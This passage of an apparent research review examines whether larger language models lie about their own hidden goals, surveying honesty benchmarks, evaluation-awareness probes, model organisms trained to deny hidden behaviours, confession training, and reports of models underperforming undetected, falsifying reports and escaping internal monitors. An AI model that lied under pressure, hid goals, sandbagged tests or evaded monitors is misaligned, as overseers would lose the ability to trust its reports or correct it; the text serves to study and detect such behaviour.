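Each of their 1,500 examples concerns a proposition with a verifiable answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020 (11.4%). A pressure prompt puts the model in a situation where the truth is unwelcome, such as drafting a press statement. In separate conversations, the researchers ask neutrally about the same proposition three times. For yes-or-no propositions, they add two indirect questions to check that the belief is stable. Another language model then records which version of the proposition each reply asserts. A statement made under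 pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts a stable belief.

Evasive replies do not count as lies, nor do cases where the neutral answers are inconsistent. The honesty score is the share of all examples without a lie, so a model also scores as honest when it is vague or has no settled belief. When Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, the automated verdicts matched their labels 86.4% of the time.

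In the 500 private examples behind Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, the model's motive for misreporting is usually to complete an assigned task. Prompts in the largest category (27%) give the model facts privately and encourage it to tell the user a different story. Other categories have it continue a draft that already contains falsehoods, invent statistics, write disinformation, or stand by a false statement it has already made. In most categories, 15% to 25% of the prompts explicitly ask for the false claim, but about half of the disinformation prompts do.

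### The 2025 scaling result

When the benchmark came out, most of the leading models lied on more than a third of the examples. Grok 2 lied on 63.0%, GPT-4o on 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 26.6%. Ren and colleagues then compared the scores of 27 models from five families with their training compute. The Spearman correlation with compute was 0.87 for accuracy and −0.60 for honesty, so models trained with more compute tended to be more accurate but also to lie more.

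This is the most direct evidence that *m* rises with scale, but the honesty score also depends on how often a model has a stable belief, because a model can lie only about propositions on which it has one. Ren and colleagues found that larger models have stable beliefs more often. Suppose that two models both lie in 40% of the cases where they have a stable belief. If the smaller one has a stable belief on 60% of the examples and the larger one on 90%, they will lie on 24% and 36% of all examples. The larger model's honesty score is then 12 points worse even though *m* is identical. In the terms of the toy calculation, the score is closer to *am* than to *m*.

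The benchmark's pressure prompts also test instruction-following, because they often call for a lie and larger models are usually better at working out what their instructions require. The negative correlation could therefore come from better instruction-following, with no change in how readily models would deceive for an aim of their own.

Ren and colleagues suspect that high honesty scores come from design decisions and fine-tuning, and two of their other results support this. They estimated how much each model values honesty by having it choose between outcomes such as returning a lost wallet and falsifying a financial report. Models that valued honesty more lied less. Two simple interventions also reduced lying without changing the model's size, though neither stopped it. An instruction to be honest raised the honesty score of Llama 2 7B by 12.2 points. Training Llama 2 13B to move its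 activations towards those it has under an honest prompt raised its score by 13.1 points.

### Families that move in opposite directions

Later in 2025, Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reported the same test on a newer set of models, including several sizes from the same families. Its formula for honesty leaves out examples where the model has no clear belief or makes no clear statement:

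honesty = (statements that match the belief) / (examples with both a clear belief and a clear statement)

This removes the problem of larger models having more beliefs to contradict. It also ignores evasions, so it makes models look somewhat more prone to lying than *m* would.

| Model | Honesty | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.2% | 64.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.2% | 72.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 70.6% | 68.8% |
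| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.1% | 50.1% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 52.4% | 59.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 48.1% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3 8B, without thinking | 52.2% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3 32B, without thinking | 45.3% | 71.7% |
| Qwen3 8B, with thinking | 51.3% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3 32B, with thinking | 52.3% | 62.1% |

Models in one family share much of their training recipe, so comparing them isolates the effect of size better than a correlation across 27 assorted models does. The trend differs between families. Honesty in Llama 3.1 stays flat from 8 to 70 billion parameters and then rises by 14 points. In Qwen2.5, it falls by 12 points over a tenfold increase in size. In Qwen3, it falls with size when the model answers immediately, but barely changes when the model reasons first.

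The differences between developers are larger than any of these. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were almost equally accurate, at 85.4% and 84.5%, but Claude's honesty score was 93.5% and Gemini's was 48.7%. Across all 21 model settings that Shanghai AI Lab tested, the Spearman correlation between honesty and accuracy was only 0.20.

### What the newest models score

The current published figures are for Anthropic's recent models. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, lists scores of 95.4% for that model, 90.3% for Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Sonnet 4.6, so the more capable models in this group were more honest.

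The pattern does not hold over a longer period. Scale Labs reports that Claude Sonnet 4, a much weaker model from 2025, scored 95.3% on the private examples, while the larger Opus 4 scored 87.9%. Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, was Anthropic's most capable model at the time, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records a lower honesty rate for it than for the other Claude models released since Mythos Preview.

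Anthropic traced the drop to prompts that steer the model towards claims such as that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. Mythos 5.1 identified the claim as false in its chain of thought but went along with it, partly because of the instructions and partly because it judged the request to be "low-harm". For this model, then, *m* depends on how harmful the model judges a lie to be. This offers little reassurance to someone testing for misaligned goals, since a misaligned model might judge harm differently from its developer.

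Scores from 2025 and 2026 are also hard to compare because people developed the pressure prompts by testing them on seven models from 2024, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two sizes of Llama 3.1, and keeping those that worked. Newer models may do better partly because nobody tuned the prompts to work on them. Anthropic uses the public examples, which could have ended up in training data, but scores above 95% on Scale Labs' private set suggest that leakage is not the main reason newer models do better.

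Models may also behave better because they recognise that they are being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that this awareness was scored as influencing Mythos 5.2's choices in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts, and that the company gave little indication of what difference it made.

The models named on the private leaderboard from other developers are older and scored much lower. GPT-4.5 Preview scored 56.9%, a March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro 55.9%, and DeepSeek R1-0528 53.0%. These scores should not be used to judge those companies' current models, but they show that in 2025 a capable model could lie about as often as a weak one, or very rarely, depending on who had trained it.

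### Whether reasoning makes models more honest

More capable models often write out their reasoning before they answer, which could help them justify lying or lead them to decide against it. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning made models more likely to choose honesty. The study gave models dilemmas in which being honest means giving something up. In one, a manager praises the user for a teammate's analysis, and the user will lose a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000 if they correct the manager. The model recommends either correcting the manager or accepting the praise.

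When the models had to answer immediately, they favoured honesty about 80% of the time, and less often the more they had to give up by being honest. When they first had to deliberate for 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences, they chose honesty more often, and longer deliberation generally had a larger effect. The effect appeared in Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and in models from the Qwen, Olmo and Gemini families. People, by contrast, tend to become less honest when they have time to think.

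Reasoning does not seem to make models more honest by building an argument for honesty. Yuan and colleagues cut off reasoning traces just before the decision and had another model guess the outcome. It guessed correctly for about 97% of the traces that ended in an honest recommendation but only about 53% of those that ended in a deceptive one, which is close to chance. Rewording the question, sampling a new answer or adding noise to the activations also flipped deceptive recommendations much more often than honest ones. Yuan and colleagues propose that honest answers occupy a larger and more stable region of the model's internal space, so a model that moves around in that space while it deliberates tends to end up in the honest region.

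If denials of a hidden goal were just as sensitive to wording, a tester could ask the same question in twenty ways and look for an occasional confession. But a model with a settled goal would have a reason to answer consistently, whereas these models were giving advice about someone else's lie and had nothing at stake.

Results on MASK are less consistent. Shanghai AI Lab found that thinking lowered the honesty of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 74.2% to 69.0%, and suggested that reasoning may sometimes enable more sophisticated deception. On Scale Labs' private examples, thinking raised the same model's score from 72.3% to 82.1%. Thinking also raised Qwen3 32B's score by 7 points in Shanghai AI Lab's results. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 49.7% at low reasoning effort and 46.8% at high effort, but the margins of error overlap. The results may disagree because MASK's prompts usually include instructions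 that favour lying, and a model may use its reasoning to work out how to follow them.

### Paid lies and flattering reports

An explicit payoff gives a model a clearer motive than a role does. In Hasani Balyani's experiments, described earlier, small vision-language models earned a simulated payment for reporting a red circle a few units away from its true position. One follow-up study made the conflict of interest explicit by telling the model that the client wanted the true value. When the prompt gave the position in words, three of the four models still shifted every report.

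The same models were very sensitive to wording. Qwen2.5-VL 3B reported the rewarded position in every text scene under the original phrasing of the payoff, but almost never did under one of five phrasings. A tester who used only one phrasing could have concluded that *m* was close to 0 or close to 1. With text, the 7B version of Qwen complied as fully as the 3B version. With images, it reported the rewarded position in 115 of 120 scenes, compared with 87 for the 3B model. Both models could read every scene, so the larger one was better at giving the false report that the payoff rewarded. This fits the idea that scale improves compliance with a motive, but the evidence comes from only two small models. Hasani Balyani does not claim that either model intended to deceive.

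A model's report can also differ from what it represents when it has nothing to gain. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) had Gemma 4 12B read about a physician who discovers that a colleague is billing an insurer for services never provided. The model then rated how far various motives explained the physician's behaviour. Just before it answered, Wu and Shi also read its activations with linear probes, one for each motive. They put the ratings and probe readings on one scale, where 1 matches texts that state the motive outright and 0 matches texts that state its opposite.

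For a physician who reported the fraud to the authorities, the probe for duty read 0.66 and the model's rating was 1.26. For one who reported it inside the clinic, the probe for concern for others read 0.05 and the rating was 0.79. The probe readings and ratings did not differ reliably for self-interest or the wish to harm the colleague. The model represented very little malice, so it was not concealing a suspicion of it, but it attributed more virtue to the physicians in its answers than it represented internally.

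No incentive explains the added virtue, so it does not meet the definition of strategic misreporting. It looks more like a habit of speaking well of people who report fraud, perhaps picked up in post-training. Four Claude models gave similarly generous ratings, though researchers outside Anthropic cannot compare those with internal readings. If models have a similar habit when they describe themselves, their reports would be too favourable without any lying. But Wu and Shi had the model rate a physician and did not ask it about its own motives.

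### From facts about the world to facts about the model

Nearly all of these results concern poverty rates, red circles and other people's motives. A tester can use them to learn about a model's hidden goals only if honesty about the world correlates with honesty about oneself.

One of Ren and colleagues' checks does use a self-report. After GPT-4o had replied to the pressure prompts, they asked it whether its previous answer was true, in a way designed to remove the pressure, for instance by taking it out of its assigned role. Its answers matched the benchmark's classification in 83.6% of the cases where it had clearly lied or clearly told the truth. So GPT-4o usually admitted a lie once it no longer had a reason to maintain it, as we would expect if the misreporting was strategic. However, the lie was visible in the conversation, and the model had nothing to lose by admitting it.

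Claude Mythos 5.1 is evidence that a model can become less honest under pressure while becoming more honest about its own work. Its honesty under pressure, as measured by MASK, fell, but in an automated audit of about 4,100 investigations, Anthropic found it less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had finished a task. Some such claims are mistakes, so the audit does not measure *m* alone. Still, a tester who relied on the MASK score would have expected the model's reports about its own work to get worse.

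Other evidence on how models describe their own work is mixed. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a 4.6% rate of dishonest code summaries for Fable 5, down from 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) describes cases where Fable 5.2 claimed that its solutions used slightly different numbers from the ones in its code, and the differences changed what the solutions did. The model's descriptions were so convincing that peralice at first suspected a bug in the graders. After a couple of days of tests, peralice tentatively concluded that Fable 5.2 lies and overclaims about as much as Opus 5.5.

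There are good reasons to doubt that a model that rarely lies about facts would also rarely lie about hidden goals. A developer can get a high MASK score by training a model to refuse when its instructions call for a lie. That training might do nothing to prevent lies that serve the model's own aim, because there is no instruction to refuse. Post-training also gives models stock answers about themselves, but not about topics such as poverty rates. The models in *Strangers to Themselves* understated their own harmful behaviour compared with that of AI agents in general.

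On the other hand, a model might have a fairly general tendency to say what it believes. Experiments that train models to admit things provide the best evidence for this.

### Teaching a model to admit mistakes

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) used a method they call self-report fine-tuning to train GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about school-level facts. The model gives a correct answer in half of the conversations and a false one in the rest. The user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model always replies honestly. The conversations never mention goals or secrets.

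The researchers then gave the model long tasks with a hidden objective and instructed it to keep the objective confidential. In one task, the model planned travel for a group while booking only American Airlines, even when that cost far more. In another, it tutored a student while trying to get their email address. Afterwards, an interrogator asked the model to choose between a statement that it had hidden goals and one that it did not.

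Without the training, GPT-4.1 never admitted to a hidden objective, but with it, detection reached an F1 score of 0.98. (F1 combines the share of hidden objectives that the model admits with the share of its admissions that are true, and 1 is perfect.) The trained model admitted to a nonexistent objective in at most 1% of cases, which implies that it admitted to real ones about 96% of the time. When questioned further, it revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, while the untrained model revealed none. The trained model still pursued its hidden objectives as successfully as before.

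Li and colleagues ran further experiments to find out why training a model to admit mistakes about subjects like cell biology also teaches it to admit a secret objective. Much of the effect disappeared when they trained the model only on the admissions and supplied the false answers as context, so it seems to matter that the model learns to produce the errors it admits. They also tried very hard questions that GPT-4.1 consistently got wrong. Training it to give the factually correct verdict on its answers mostly failed to carry over to hidden objectives, while training it to say what it believed, even though that was false, worked much better. This suggests that the training affects whether the model reports what it believes, which is what a tester would want.

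The model might also have seemed more honest after self-report fine-tuning because it had become worse at following instructions, since only an instruction kept it from confessing. When the system's instructions conflicted with the user's, GPT-4.1 followed the system's 72% of the time before the training and 61% after it. Li and colleagues think this contributed to the result but was unlikely to be the main cause. They recommend testing the method in settings where confessing breaks no instruction.

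They also acknowledge that an instruction in the prompt to keep a secret may be a weak motive, and that models could behave differently when their goals come from training. They fine-tuned only GPT-4.1, so the experiment does not show whether the method works better or worse on larger models. Even without this fine-tuning, models differ in how much they reveal. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, gave away up to 40% of the details of its hidden objectives.

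The hidden objective was also written in the prompt, so the model had almost perfect access to it. Suppose *m* falls to 0.04, the false-alarm rate is 0.01 and one model in ten has a hidden goal. If *a* is 1, a denial lowers the probability of a hidden goal from 10% to 0.4%. If *a* is only 0.3, a denial after the same training lowers it only to 7.4%. The technique can make a model report information it has about itself, but it doesn't help detect goals that the model cannot report.

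### Confessions and a second personality

Training can give a model a motive to hide misbehaviour, and OpenAI has tried to remove that motive. If a model earns reward for appearing to complete a task, it could lose that reward by admitting that it cheated. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's method, in which the model gives its main answer and then writes a separate confession. The reward for an honest confession does not depend on the answer's score, so admitting to misbehaviour carries no penalty. OpenAI reported that the confessions missed little of the misbehaviour.

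That design deals with a motive that comes from the reward. A harder test would use a model with an aim that a confession would defeat, such as one that expects its developer to retrain it if it reveals its goal. Such a model could lose more by confessing than it would gain from the reward for honesty. A low miss rate on ordinary misbehaviour would not establish how it would act.

Dietz and colleagues worry that confessions and self-report fine-tuning both change the weights the model uses for ordinary work. They train the honest behaviour into an adapter, which they switch on only after the model has answered. With the adapter on, the model reviews its answer as a separate "honest persona". The adapter is off while the model works, so training it cannot affect the main answer.

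They tested this on a Llama 3.3 70B model organism that exploits fictional biases in the system that scores its answers. One such bias is a preference for answers that give countries' populations in brackets. The model's makers had also trained it to deny exploiting these biases, so its denials came from training and not just from an instruction in the prompt.

| Reviewer | Exploitative answers caught | Clean answers passed |
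|---|---|---|
| Model organism itself | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| Model organism with honest persona | 96.6% | 95.3% |

The ordinary Llama model caught nearly half of the exploitative answers just by reading them, so part of the task needs no self-knowledge. It had also received no training in reviewing answers, so the difference between 46.1% and 96.6% combines the benefit of that training with the benefit of access to the organism's internal states. The written reviews are better evidence of access, because in many of them the honest persona named the specific fictional bias, which an outsider could not have known about. The result also held when Dietz and colleagues left out all training topics related to exploiting a scoring system.

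This is a stronger test of trained denial than any applied to self-report fine-tuning. It still does not show that the method would overcome an aim of the model's own, since the organism learned to deny its behaviour because its makers rewarded denials. The benchmark result covers only one size of model, and each version of the method had only one training run. The technique gives the tester more truthful reports, but it does not make the main model more honest. With the adapter switched off, the original model would still deny everything, so its *m* is unchanged.

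### The trend in the misreporting rate

The early finding that models lie more as they grow does not hold in general. Within model families, larger models sometimes lie more and sometimes less, and the highest honesty scores belong to capable models from a developer that trains for honesty. But honesty does not reliably improve with scale either. Mythos 5.1 was more capable than its predecessors but lied more under pressure, and the score fell in a single release. For claims about the world, the safest reading is that *m* depends much more on training than on size, and that larger models will tend to be better at following whatever motive their training leaves in place.

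It is unknown whether larger models misreport their own goals more often when they have a motive. None of the experiments described here gave models of several sizes a strong aim of their own to protect and then asked them about it. In the nearest result, GPT-4.1 denied its hidden objective every time, though its only motive was an instruction to keep a secret. This is a reason not to borrow a value of *m* from MASK, where even the least honest model in Shanghai AI Lab's tests lied in only about 55% of clear cases. That rate is below the two-thirds at which, in the toy calculation, lying would cancel out a threefold gain in access.

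## Whether larger models conceal more skilfully

A lie about a hidden goal is useful to a model only if nobody catches it. In the toy calculation, checks catch half the lies of the model that usually lies. If it became more skilful and they caught only a quarter, the chance that it had a hidden goal after denying one would rise from 5.3% to 7.3%, about the same as for the honest model with poor access.

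Lying without being caught takes several skills. The model has to detect when a truthful answer would work against its goals and when someone is testing it. It has to keep its account consistent across questions and conversations. It also has to keep the truth out of anything a tester can read, such as its chain of thought and activations.

Existing tests probably miss some of this skill. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 benchmarks for deception, all of which test for outright falsehoods. Only nine test for leaving out relevant facts, and three touch on statements that are true but misleading. A model that hid its goal by carefully choosing which true statements to make would look honest on nearly all of these benchmarks.

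### Seeing what the truth would cost

Predicting that the truth would have bad consequences requires a model to work out what someone else believes and how they would act on it. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, review early evidence that this ability grew between model generations. In one scenario, a burglar asks where an expensive item is. GPT-4 consistently recommended pointing to the wrong room, while a version of GPT-3 failed even in simple scenarios of this kind. It is unclear whether the improvement came from size, memorised text or new training methods.

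Later models went well beyond this. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested GPT-5 for deception before OpenAI released it in 2025. According to *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, the model would submit falsified measurements to auditors to avoid regulatory violations, and would underperform on tests to avoid losing capabilities. It deceived less often than the earlier model o3, so a newer model can recognise that honesty would disadvantage it and still deceive less. That disadvantage is unusually easy to see when a model is asked about hidden goals, so a capable model would probably recognise it.

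### The disputed power law

A model hardly needs evaluation awareness to see that "Do you have a goal you have not told us about?" is a test question. Evaluation awareness matters more when the tester checks the answer by watching how the model behaves in a situation that looks real, because a model that recognised the check could behave as if it had no hidden goal.

Researchers usually measure a model's ability to recognise tests by how well the model, or a probe reading its activations, separates test prompts from ordinary ones. The standard score is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen test prompt gets a more test-like score than a randomly chosen ordinary prompt. Random guessing scores 0.5, and perfect separation scores 1.

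Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, reported that models' ability to distinguish tests from deployment follows a power law, meaning it grows as a fixed power of model size. They studied 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they built a probe from the difference in average activations between the test and deployment sides of 203 synthetic contrasts, then applied it to 400 other prompts. The probes worked better in larger models, and they proposed using the trend to forecast deceptive behaviour in future models.

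The law looks weaker on inspection. Chaudhary and colleagues left out the Qwen models, whose scores did not rise with size, arguing that these models may have seen benchmark data in training. They also reported each model's best layer, which favours larger models because they have more layers to choose from. Even a perfect probe would show only that the information is present in the activations, not that the model behaves deceptively.

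In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) tested more sizes within each family and included Qwen again. He also asked each model directly whether a prompt came from a test or from real use.

| Model | Probe AUROC (chance 0.5) | Accuracy when asked (chance 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 56.0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 49.2% |
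| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.792 | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.690 | 59.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.754 | 61.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.730 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 50.7% |

As the models get larger, Qwen's scores rise and fall with no clear trend, while Gemma's drop steadily on both measures. Gemma's scores fell even though Manek picked the best layer for each model, a method that favours larger models. The highest probe score, 0.873, came from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters that did no better than chance when asked. Manek found no sign that the models had memorised the prompts, which weakens the reason for leaving Qwen out.

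In the two largest Qwen models, the signal was strongest in the first few layers. Manek suggests that larger models may represent the distinction earlier and more abstractly. The result could also mean that the probe was detecting vocabulary, since the first layers do little more than encode individual words.

### Weak growth with size, stronger effects from training

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a much broader study, found that larger models were slightly better at telling tests from real use. It tested 37 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on 500 conversations. AUROC rose by about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in parameters. Within families, models trained to follow instructions scored 0.05 to 0.17 higher than versions without that training. On the same trend line, matching those gains through size alone would take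 a model 5 to 270 times larger. Letting a model reason before answering made no reliable difference.

The best model, Qwen3 14B, scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. If the trend held, a model would need more than 400 billion parameters to match them. But this extrapolation is unreliable because training matters so much.

Much of what the models detected was formatting. When Nayan and colleagues used prompts that separated benchmark-style formatting from testing, the best score fell to 0.622 and Llama 3.1 8B dropped from 0.644 to 0.491. A model that relies on formatting would recognise a multiple-choice exam but probably not a test disguised as ordinary office work. The models' activations held more information than their answers, though. Rewording a different set of questions badly disrupted some models' answers, but probes still separated test prompts from ordinary ones with an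 AUROC of at least 0.98.

Nayan and colleagues then compared six measures related to evaluation awareness across the models. Only one of the 15 correlations between them was significant. Models that were better at spotting tests changed their responses to harmful requests less when the framing changed (a correlation of −0.79), and this held after controlling for size. If models used this ability to behave well only when tested, one would expect the better spotters to change their responses more. Models complied with harmful requests less often both when told that a grader would assess the response and when told that the situation was real, which is hard to explain as strategic good behaviour.

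### Recognising a test without mentioning it

Frontier models are better at recognising when they are being tested, but developers have often measured this by counting how often a model says so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a case where that count was misleading. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, compared Claude Opus 4.5 with its successor, Opus 4.6. Spontaneous mentions of being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, but the share of tests the models identified when asked afterwards rose from 12.5% to 45.5%. Asking may prompt a model to consider for the first time that it was being tested, so the second measure could overstate what Opus 4.6 recognised during the interaction.

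Looking inside the model avoids that problem but creates others. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's report about Claude Mythos Preview, gives the results of one such analysis. The model's activations suggested that it was considering whether it was in a test in about 29% of transcripts. The analysis also broke the transcripts down into turns:

| Signs of evaluation awareness | Share of turns |
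|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Unclear internal signs | 9.4% |
| Clear internal signs only | 6.5% |
| Mentioned in the text only | 0.8% |
| Both | 0.3% |

The model mentioned a test in fewer than 5% of the turns with clear internal signs of awareness. But the internal method missed about three-quarters of the turns where the model did mention a test. Either the method misses a lot of awareness or some of the mentions did not reflect any, so the 29% figure is only a rough estimate.

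Newer Claude models show no steady trend in how often they mention tests. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned them significantly more than earlier models, and that its internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use. The effects on its behaviour were modest. Anthropic also reported significant rates of evaluation awareness in Mythos 5, which the model did not always put into words.

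A model that recognises a test without mentioning it may not be hiding anything. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that silence is normal even in models with no evident motive for it. They tested six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. In every model, a probe could separate tests from ordinary prompts with an AUROC above 0.7 at its best layer, yet at least 93.9% of replies contained no hint of awareness. The strength of the internal signal on a given prompt barely predicted whether the model would mention a test. Artificially strengthening the signal increased mentions, so the two are connected, but ordinary variation in the signal seems to have little effect.

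Heidari and colleagues also traced the signal through the training of two Olmo 3 models. It was already present after pretraining, became clearer after fine-tuning on example answers, and then changed little. This fits the finding that post-training matters more than size, and suggests that a developer can increase evaluation awareness without intending to.

### Which tests a model recognises

Testers would most like to know whether models recognise the tests that matter for safety. Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 27B to add a section sign (§) to its reply whenever it recognised a test, and to keep any mention of the test out of its reasoning. The sign gave them a prompt-by-prompt record of when the model recognised a test without saying so.

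The sign appeared on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a standard exam-style benchmark, but on only 5.0% of harmful requests used in safety testing and 0.2% of scenarios in which an AI agent has a chance to misbehave. It appeared more often in conversations with real users (14.8%) than in either of those last two sets. When the prompt stated that the model was being evaluated, the sign appeared on 94.3% of the harmful requests, so the model could produce it there but seldom recognised those requests as tests without being told.

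The sign probably misses some cases where the model recognizes an evaluation. Before this training, the same model had written in its reasoning that the request looked like an evaluation for 14% of the harmful requests. The results also come from one mid-sized model, and the frontier results above suggest that larger models recognize evaluations more often. Still, the gap between exam questions and safety scenarios is so wide that an average score over both would be misleading.

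Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the sign from the model's activations using three families of interpretability methods, but none did so reliably. It can therefore be hard to work out what a model is leaving unsaid about a test, even when training taught it to stay silent and it isn't doing so strategically.

### Keeping a story straight

Games that reward deception test lying more directly, though most measure willingness to lie better than skill at it. In *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), a model joins a party game at its decisive moment, with a secret role as leader of one side. The other players demand to know which side it is on, and it will probably lose if it tells the truth but may win by lying. All 38 models tested lied at least once.

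DeLeeuw and colleagues ran between 2 and 30 trials per model, so whether a model lied at least once is a poor basis for comparing models. A model that lies in 10% of trials has a 19% chance of lying at least once in 2 trials and a 96% chance in 30. The earlier moves also came from an invented transcript, so the model did not have to persuade anyone or remember its own earlier lies. The result establishes that lying under this incentive is common, but not whether skill changes with model size.

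Older studies that used games did test whether the lie worked. Keller and Eisenmann describe a 2023 study of Hoodwinked, a game in which one player is secretly a killer. As the killer, GPT-4 avoided being caught more often than smaller models. In another early study, a system that combined GPT-4 with a separately trained strategy won as often as people when playing the deceiver in Werewolf. These models are old, and success in such games depends on the listeners as well as the liar. A larger model's success at fooling smaller ones is weak evidence of how it would do against investigators that had improved as much.

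*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the tester's problem, because its models have traits to hide. The researchers made 56 model organisms from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or trying to make users emotionally attached to the model. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess.

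That training substantially reduced confessions. Training that penalised confessions worked better than training that only gave examples of replies that revealed nothing. Models that had learned from documents still confessed more readily than models that had learned from conversations. The same training produced low confession rates in versions built on Qwen3 14B, so a model does not have to be very large to learn to deny a trait.

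Low confession rates can also reflect ignorance. Most of the models that learned from conversations did not confess reliably even before they were trained not to, although some did when Sheshadri and colleagues supplied the opening words of the reply. Perhaps these models could show the behaviour without being able to describe it well. If so, part of what looks like better concealment is a lower access rate *a*.

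Denying a trait is also easier than keeping it out of behaviour. An automated investigator could reliably identify flattery, self-promotion and emotional bonding by chatting with the models, because these behaviours showed up in ordinary replies. Subtler traits were harder to find. Averaged across its tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2% on the hardest. A model with a goal of its own would have to decide not only what to say about it but also when to act on it, which these models did not learn to do.

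### Keeping internal traces quiet

A model that conceals something in its output may still reveal it in its activations. Lindsey tested whether models can control their internal representations, using the concept vectors from his injection experiments. He asked Claude models to write out a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". He then measured how closely the activations matched the vector for that word, and compared this with the match when he told the model not to think about it.

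All the models represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. The gap was typically larger in earlier, less capable models. Promising a reward for thinking about the word had much the same effect as an instruction. Mentioning the word in other positive or negative phrases had a much weaker effect or none, so the models were responding to more than its presence in the prompt.

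In all the Claude 3 models, the trace was still present in the final layer, just before the network produces its next word. In newer models such as Opus 4.1, it had faded to its normal level by then, so the model could carry the thought without it affecting the output. This part of the experiment most resembles better concealment, but a tester with access to the activations could still read the trace in earlier layers. In most models, the trace also stayed above its normal level when the model was told not to think about the word, so suppression was incomplete.

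Lindsey notes that this kind of control may not require introspection and probably uses much the same mechanisms as talking about a concept when asked to. The experiment shows that an instruction can change a model's internal representations. It does not show that a model can keep the truth about itself out of them, because the word was harmless and the models had nothing to hide.

The absence of an expected trace of deception is also weak evidence of control. When DeLeeuw and colleagues examined a model's internal features on examples of lies from their game, most of the features automatically labelled as related to deception stayed inactive. Suppressing such features in Llama 3.3 70B did not stop it lying. The labels may be wrong. In a separate insider-trading test, unlabelled features distinguished responses that broke the rules from refusals.

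The strongest evidence of growing skill concerns the chain of thought. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. In tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could underperform undetected, and it sometimes escaped OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid messages in innocent-looking text, and suggests that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

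These results come mainly from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, so they measure what it can do when asked rather than how often it would choose to. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. OpenAI counts this as evidence of better alignment. Astra may be more skilled at evasion but less inclined to use that skill, though the lower number of flags is harder to interpret because Astra also reveals less to its monitors.

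### Whether introspection makes concealment better

The skills in this section have improved unevenly. Evaluation awareness rises only weakly with size in open models, and a 14B model can learn to deny having a trait. Control over written reasoning improved between two frontier models, but they may differ in training as much as in scale. None of these results requires better self-knowledge, since assessing a situation and controlling a text are useful for many other tasks.

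Lindsey's results do not settle whether introspection helps with deception. Opus 4 and 4.1 were the best at detecting injected concepts, and in Opus 4.1 the trace of a deliberate thought faded before the output. But the difference in this trace between thinking and not thinking about a word was often larger in weaker models, which were worse at detection. If detecting concepts and controlling thoughts relied on a single skill, the pattern across models should have been more consistent.

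The AuditBench results suggest, if anything, that models better able to describe their own behaviour conceal it less. Models trained on descriptions of their behaviour, which could presumably put it into words more easily, confessed more than the others, even after training not to. But the two groups also acquired the behaviour in different ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of access. The earlier result on small vision-language models suggests the opposite, since they told more precise lies when they had the relevant fact in words, though that fact was about a picture and not about the model.

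An experiment could show that introspection causes better concealment only if it improved introspection alone, gave the model a reason to hide something, and measured whether its lies became harder to catch. None of the experiments described here did all three. A model needs some introspective access to conceal something strategically, but more detailed self-knowledge than that might make little difference if the model only has to keep denying what it is hiding.

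## Whether false reports become easier to detect with scale

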